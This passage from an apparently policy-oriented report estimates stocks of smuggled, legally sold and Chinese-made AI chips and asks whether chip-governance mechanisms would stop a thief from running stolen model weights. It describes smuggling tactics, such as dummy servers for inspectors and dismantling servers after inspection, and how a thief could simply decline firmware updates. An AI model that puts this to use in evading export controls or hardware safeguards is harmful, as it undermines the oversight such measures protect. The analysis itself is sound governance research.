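Epoch AI estimated the size of the smuggling trade in two ways. For the export side, it added up allegations from indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then scaled it up on the assumption that investigators had probably detected about a quarter of the trade. For the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of sellers by the volume each seemed to handle. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents.

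The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, starts from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's method for the Chinese side. All three also rest on guesses about what investigators have missed. If investigators had detected 80% of the trade instead of 25%, Epoch AI's export-side figure would be less than a third as large.

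Single cases have a large effect on estimates of chip smuggling. The allegations about Super Micro's servers and the Singapore-based company Megaspeed make up about 250,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's table of cases. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Super Micro indictment became public.

Customs records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. A difference this large is hard to dismiss, although countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons.

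The uncertainty hardly matters for someone who wants to run a single copy of a model. At 16 chips per copy, even CNAS's lowest figure of 10,000 chips would be enough for 625 copies of the trillion-parameter model. Epoch AI's median, which corresponds to about 466,000 physical chips, would be enough for about 29,000 copies.

### Routes and prosecutions

In September, C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, published a closer look at the routes. It found Chinese government records showing that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The buyers obtained them through uncredentialed companies, as part of contracts worth millions of dollars. If one buyer had all 56 chips, and each had 80 gigabytes of memory, that buyer could run three copies of the model.

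C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists such purchases by universities in Beijing, Shanghai, Xiamen, Kunming, Changchun and Nanjing. Peking University's Health Science Centre awarded a contract for restricted networking equipment, with medical AI as the stated purpose. Such equipment links chips at high speed, so it matters more for a large cluster than for a model that fits on two servers.

C4ADS also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. These shipments and the university purchases total about $15 million, less than 1% of the sum in the Super Micro case. C4ADS counted only chips named explicitly in public documents, and it considers its totals almost certainly too low.

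Its third finding concerned Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025 and whose complicated ownership may have ties to China. Epoch AI quotes reporting that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but that Nvidia found servers equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 went to China.

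In the largest prosecution of 2026, prosecutors in March charged three people associated with Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China. A contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). The co-founder pleaded not guilty (Gerut, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, 2026). Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of servers in China, although it also alleges that most of the servers went there.

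The defendants allegedly set out dummy servers for inspectors and used hair dryers to remove and attach labels, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Pass the Chip Security Act* (2026). It also describes a second case from March, in which two Americans and a Chinese national allegedly plotted to send China 600 restricted chips worth $170 million. That is more than $280,000 each, so the 600 are probably whole servers. In the Californian case from October, which involved more than $300 million of servers, federal authorities arrested the company's owner, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

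Chips can also be smuggled after passing a genuine inspection. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (December 2025) relayed a report, based on unnamed sources, that suppliers to the Chinese developer DeepSeek had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in data centres where they were legal, waited for inspectors to approve them, then dismantled the servers and shipped them to China. Regular pings would have revealed that the chips had gone.

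Some chips pass through the United States before going abroad. A CBS News investigation found that some US-based companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced chips to other companies in South-East Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). The June version of the Chip Security Act would not cover such chips until somebody exported them.

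Few now dispute that chip smuggling happens. Huang said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to an opinion piece in CyberScoop, but he told senators the opposite in December 2026. CSET calls diversion to unauthorised countries, including China, "indisputable", but accepts that nobody knows the exact volume.

### Chips that China bought legally

A thief in China may not need smuggled chips, because many were sold there legally. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers legally bought about 1.9 million Nvidia AI chips between 2020 and April 2025. The United States restricted the A100 in October 2022, and Nvidia then designed the A800, H800 and H20 for the Chinese market to comply with successive versions of the rules.

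| Chip | When China could buy it | Estimated number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 and H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 237,000 | 155,000 |
| H20 | After October 2023, until April 2025 | 1.5 million | 224,000 |

H100-equivalents understate how useful the H20 is to someone with stolen weights. The chip has only about 15% of the arithmetic power of an H200, but its memory is fast, and it is arguably better than the H100 for inference, according to ChinaTalk. Each H20 has more than 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 1.5 million sold could hold over 90,000 copies of the trillion-parameter model.

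The rules meant to slow China's AI developers limited chips' arithmetic speed and, at first, the speed of the links between chips. Both matter greatly for training. Nvidia could comply by reducing them while keeping the memory fast, so China could still build up a large stock of chips suited to inference.

Legal sales resumed in 2026, on a smaller scale. In January the United States began considering, case by case, applications to export the more powerful H200 to China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that House records list licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips from December 2025 to May 2026, marked "Approved, not shipped". The first H200s arrived in August. Each buyer's American licence was understood to allow up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China, according to James's *H200 AI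 GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending on 25 October. At $25,000 to $30,000 per chip, this would be roughly 80,000 to 96,000 chips. Nvidia has since stopped shipping them and has not said why or whether the halt is permanent, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carries a Reuters report.

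### Chinese-made accelerators

American regulators cannot require Huawei to build a location check or a licence into its chips. Huawei is China's largest maker of AI accelerators, and Epoch AI estimates that it produced 800,000 of them in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 output equals about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

The Council on Foreign Relations reached a similar result using a different method. It made deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei's production, including two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, and still found that Huawei's computing power would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027.

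These comparisons measure arithmetic performance, which is Huawei's weak point. Its most powerful current design, the Ascend 950DT, performs 8-bit arithmetic at about half the speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's chips compare better on memory capacity and speed, which matter most for holding a model and generating text.

| Chip | Memory | Chips needed to hold 1,000 gigabytes | Memory speed per second |
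|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 13 | About 3.4 TB |
| Ascend 910C | 128 GB | 8 | 3.2 TB |
| Ascend 950PR | 128 GB | 8 | 1.6 TB |
| Ascend 950DT, smaller version | 96 GB | 11 | 4 TB |
| Ascend 950DT, larger version | 144 GB | 7 | 4 TB |

Eight Ascend 910Cs could barely hold the weights, so a thief would want a few more for the stored context. Sixteen could together read about 51 terabytes per second. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, the chips must read 100 gigabytes to generate each token, so the theoretical limit is about 510 tokens per second for a single user. Real speeds would be far lower because the chips must also exchange data, but even a tenth of the limit would be faster than most people read.

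Huawei's software is a bigger handicap for training than for inference. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says that Chinese-made chips already run popular models. The handicap in training may be shrinking. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the Chinese company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators.

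A thief would also have to adapt the stolen model to unfamiliar hardware. Developers write their software mainly for Nvidia's chips or their own, and a model with an unusual design might run slowly on an Ascend, or not at all, until engineers rewrote parts of its software. A state laboratory could do this more easily than a small criminal group.

Production may not keep rising at this year's pace. Leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips, and China makes very little of it. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before US controls took effect in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects these to run out in 2026. Of this year's 1.5 million Ascends, only about 240,000 use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Half use a slower kind that is easier to obtain, which is why the 950PR in the table has such a low memory speed.

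If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could remain at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. That comparison is based on arithmetic speed. Memory speed is a better guide to inference, and by that measure the 2028 figure would be 3.2%. Even 1% of Nvidia's output in 2028 would be around a million H100-equivalents.

ChinaTalk estimates that, among other Chinese companies, Alibaba has sold 470,000 accelerators, Baidu 200,000, Cambricon 170,000 and Hygon 160,000. It estimates that all Chinese-made chips together amount to about 904,000 H100-equivalents, roughly twice its estimate for smuggled chips. However, it doubts that the Chinese-made chips perform as well as their specifications suggest.

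Some large data centres already run on Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes one in Inner Mongolia whose Ascend 910B and 910C chips have the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. That is only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, but thousands of times what one copy of a model needs.

Chinese accelerators may soon be easier to find outside China. In September 2026 Malaysia was considering Huawei chips for its national AI projects, according to Semafor's *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips despite US warnings* (2026). Malaysia would be the first foreign government known to have chosen Chinese chips over American ones. The chips were attractive because Huawei was offering steep discounts during a global memory shortage. If other countries followed, a thief could rent ungoverned chips without dealing with smugglers or anyone in China.

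### Adding mechanisms to older chips

Manufacturers can use updates to add some mechanisms to chips they have already sold, because many of these chips contain signing keys, counters and protection against reinstalling old firmware. Other mechanisms need new hardware.

| Mechanism | Can an update add it? | What the owner must do |
|---|---|---|
| Ping-based location check | Yes, if the chip has a protected signing key | Install the update and keep the chip connected |
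| Offline licence | Probably, on chips like the H100 | Install the update and obtain licences |
| Usage meter | A basic one, using existing counters | Install the update and leave the readings alone |
| Sealed enclosure or security blocks throughout the chip | No | Buy new hardware |

The main difficulty, shown in the last column, is that somebody with control of the server has to install any new firmware the manufacturer writes and signs. Until then the chip keeps running the old version, whose signature remains valid. Protection against reinstalling old firmware works only after the chip has accepted the new version, so it does not help here. A thief could decline the update, and a chip in a server with no outside connection would never receive it.

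Honest owners have reasons to cooperate. CNAS suggested that BIS could require chip owners outside the United States to prove periodically that their chips are not in China, as a condition for importing more. This would work well with a cloud company that plans to expand. Nvidia could also limit repairs or new software versions to chips that have the update.

None of this would have much effect on someone with 16 chips and a working copy of a stolen model, because they would not need to buy more chips and their existing software would still run the model. Buyers of smuggled chips have already given up Nvidia's support, although ChinaTalk notes that it is unclear how well other engineers can repair large clusters without it.

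Retrofitting would therefore mainly convert ungoverned chips whose owners obey the law. It would still help against a thief who rents chips, because he could not remove licensing firmware from a neocloud's servers himself.

### How quickly ungoverned chips would lose their share

New chips will soon outnumber old ones, whatever happens to the firmware. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. Suppose that the total stock of computing power also grows 2.5-fold per year, and that every chip made from now on is governed. Today's chips then make up:

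- 1 ÷ 2.5 = 40% of the total after one year
- 1 ÷ 2.5² = 16% after two years
- 1 ÷ 2.5³ ≈ 6% after three years

New additions and the total stock of computing capacity can grow at different rates, but the two rates are close at present. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that total computing capacity rose 2.6-fold over a year, while capacity for running AI agents rose 4.6-fold because newer chips are especially good at this work. If agent capacity kept growing at that rate, today's chips would provide 22% of it after one year and about 5% after two.

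The number of old chips would fall slowly. If 5% failed each year, 86% would still be working after three years.

The assumption that every new chip is governed is also too optimistic. Suppose instead that 4% of new computing power comes from Chinese-made chips, roughly the ratio of Huawei's output to Nvidia's this year. The table sets today's stock at 100.

| | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
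|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total computing power | 100 | 250 | 625 | 1,563 |
| Ungoverned, if all new chips are governed | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ungoverned, if 4% of new computing power is not | 100 | 106 | 121 | 159 |
| Ungoverned share in the 4% case | 100% | 42% | 19% | 10% |

In the 4% case, the ungoverned share of computing power falls to a tenth in three years, even though the amount of ungoverned computing power grows by more than half.

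Delay makes a larger difference than either assumption. If governments wait two years before requiring a mechanism, manufacturers will have produced chips without one equal to more than five times today's stock, so the ungoverned stock would start at 625 instead of 100.

The calculation describes a thief's shrinking share of usable chips only if the new chips have a mechanism that can stop them from working, such as an expiring licence. A location check alone would leave stolen chips usable.

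### Stopping all use, or limiting its scale

These numbers are discouraging if the aim is to prevent anyone from running a stolen model. Even if regulators governed 99.99% of a world stock of 20 million H100s, the remaining 2,000 could run 125 copies, at 16 chips each. It does not help if ungoverned chips make up a smaller share of the world's computing power, because a thief needs only 16 chips whether that share is 40% or 6%.

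The evidence for this reading is strong because it does not depend on the disputed estimates. CNAS's lowest figure for smuggling is enough to support it, and so are the legally sold H20s alone. A thief also would not stand out among other buyers. One Chinese seller told the *New York Times* in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, according to Epoch AI. An order of that size could run thousands of agents at the full rate in the earlier table.

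These chips matter less if the aim is to limit how widely a thief can use the model. A million agents would need 33,000 to 330,000 H100s, or 7% to 71% of Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled through 2025. No criminal group could quietly buy so many. Outside China, the group would also have to find them among older chips that owners already use for other work.

It is less clear how tightly supply would limit a user in China. ChinaTalk's estimates for legally bought, smuggled and domestic chips add up to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside the country, roughly 9% of the world total it uses for comparison. Smuggling grew after the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, with more than $1 billion of chips reportedly reaching China in about three months. This suggests that buyers could not get enough chips by other means. However, CNAS cites a *Financial Times* report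 from September 2024 that Nvidia chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. Chips may have become scarcer since then, but neither the smuggling nor the rental prices are a good measure of how many chips a thief could obtain today.

Chip scarcity would limit a state less than a criminal group, because a state could take chips from other users. In theory, the Horinger data centre alone could run between 240,000 and 2.4 million agents at the rates assumed earlier. Its Ascend chips would probably run fewer in practice, and China would have to give up the site's other uses. But scarcity would not stop a determined government from using a stolen model on a large scale.

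An ageing supply of chips limits a thief most when his success depends on how much computing power he has relative to everyone else. For example, if he uses the model to look for flaws in software, defenders with 15 times as much computing power as today might find and fix many of them first. But growth in other people's computing power gives no protection if he needs the model only once, to help with a task that a few copies could do in a month.
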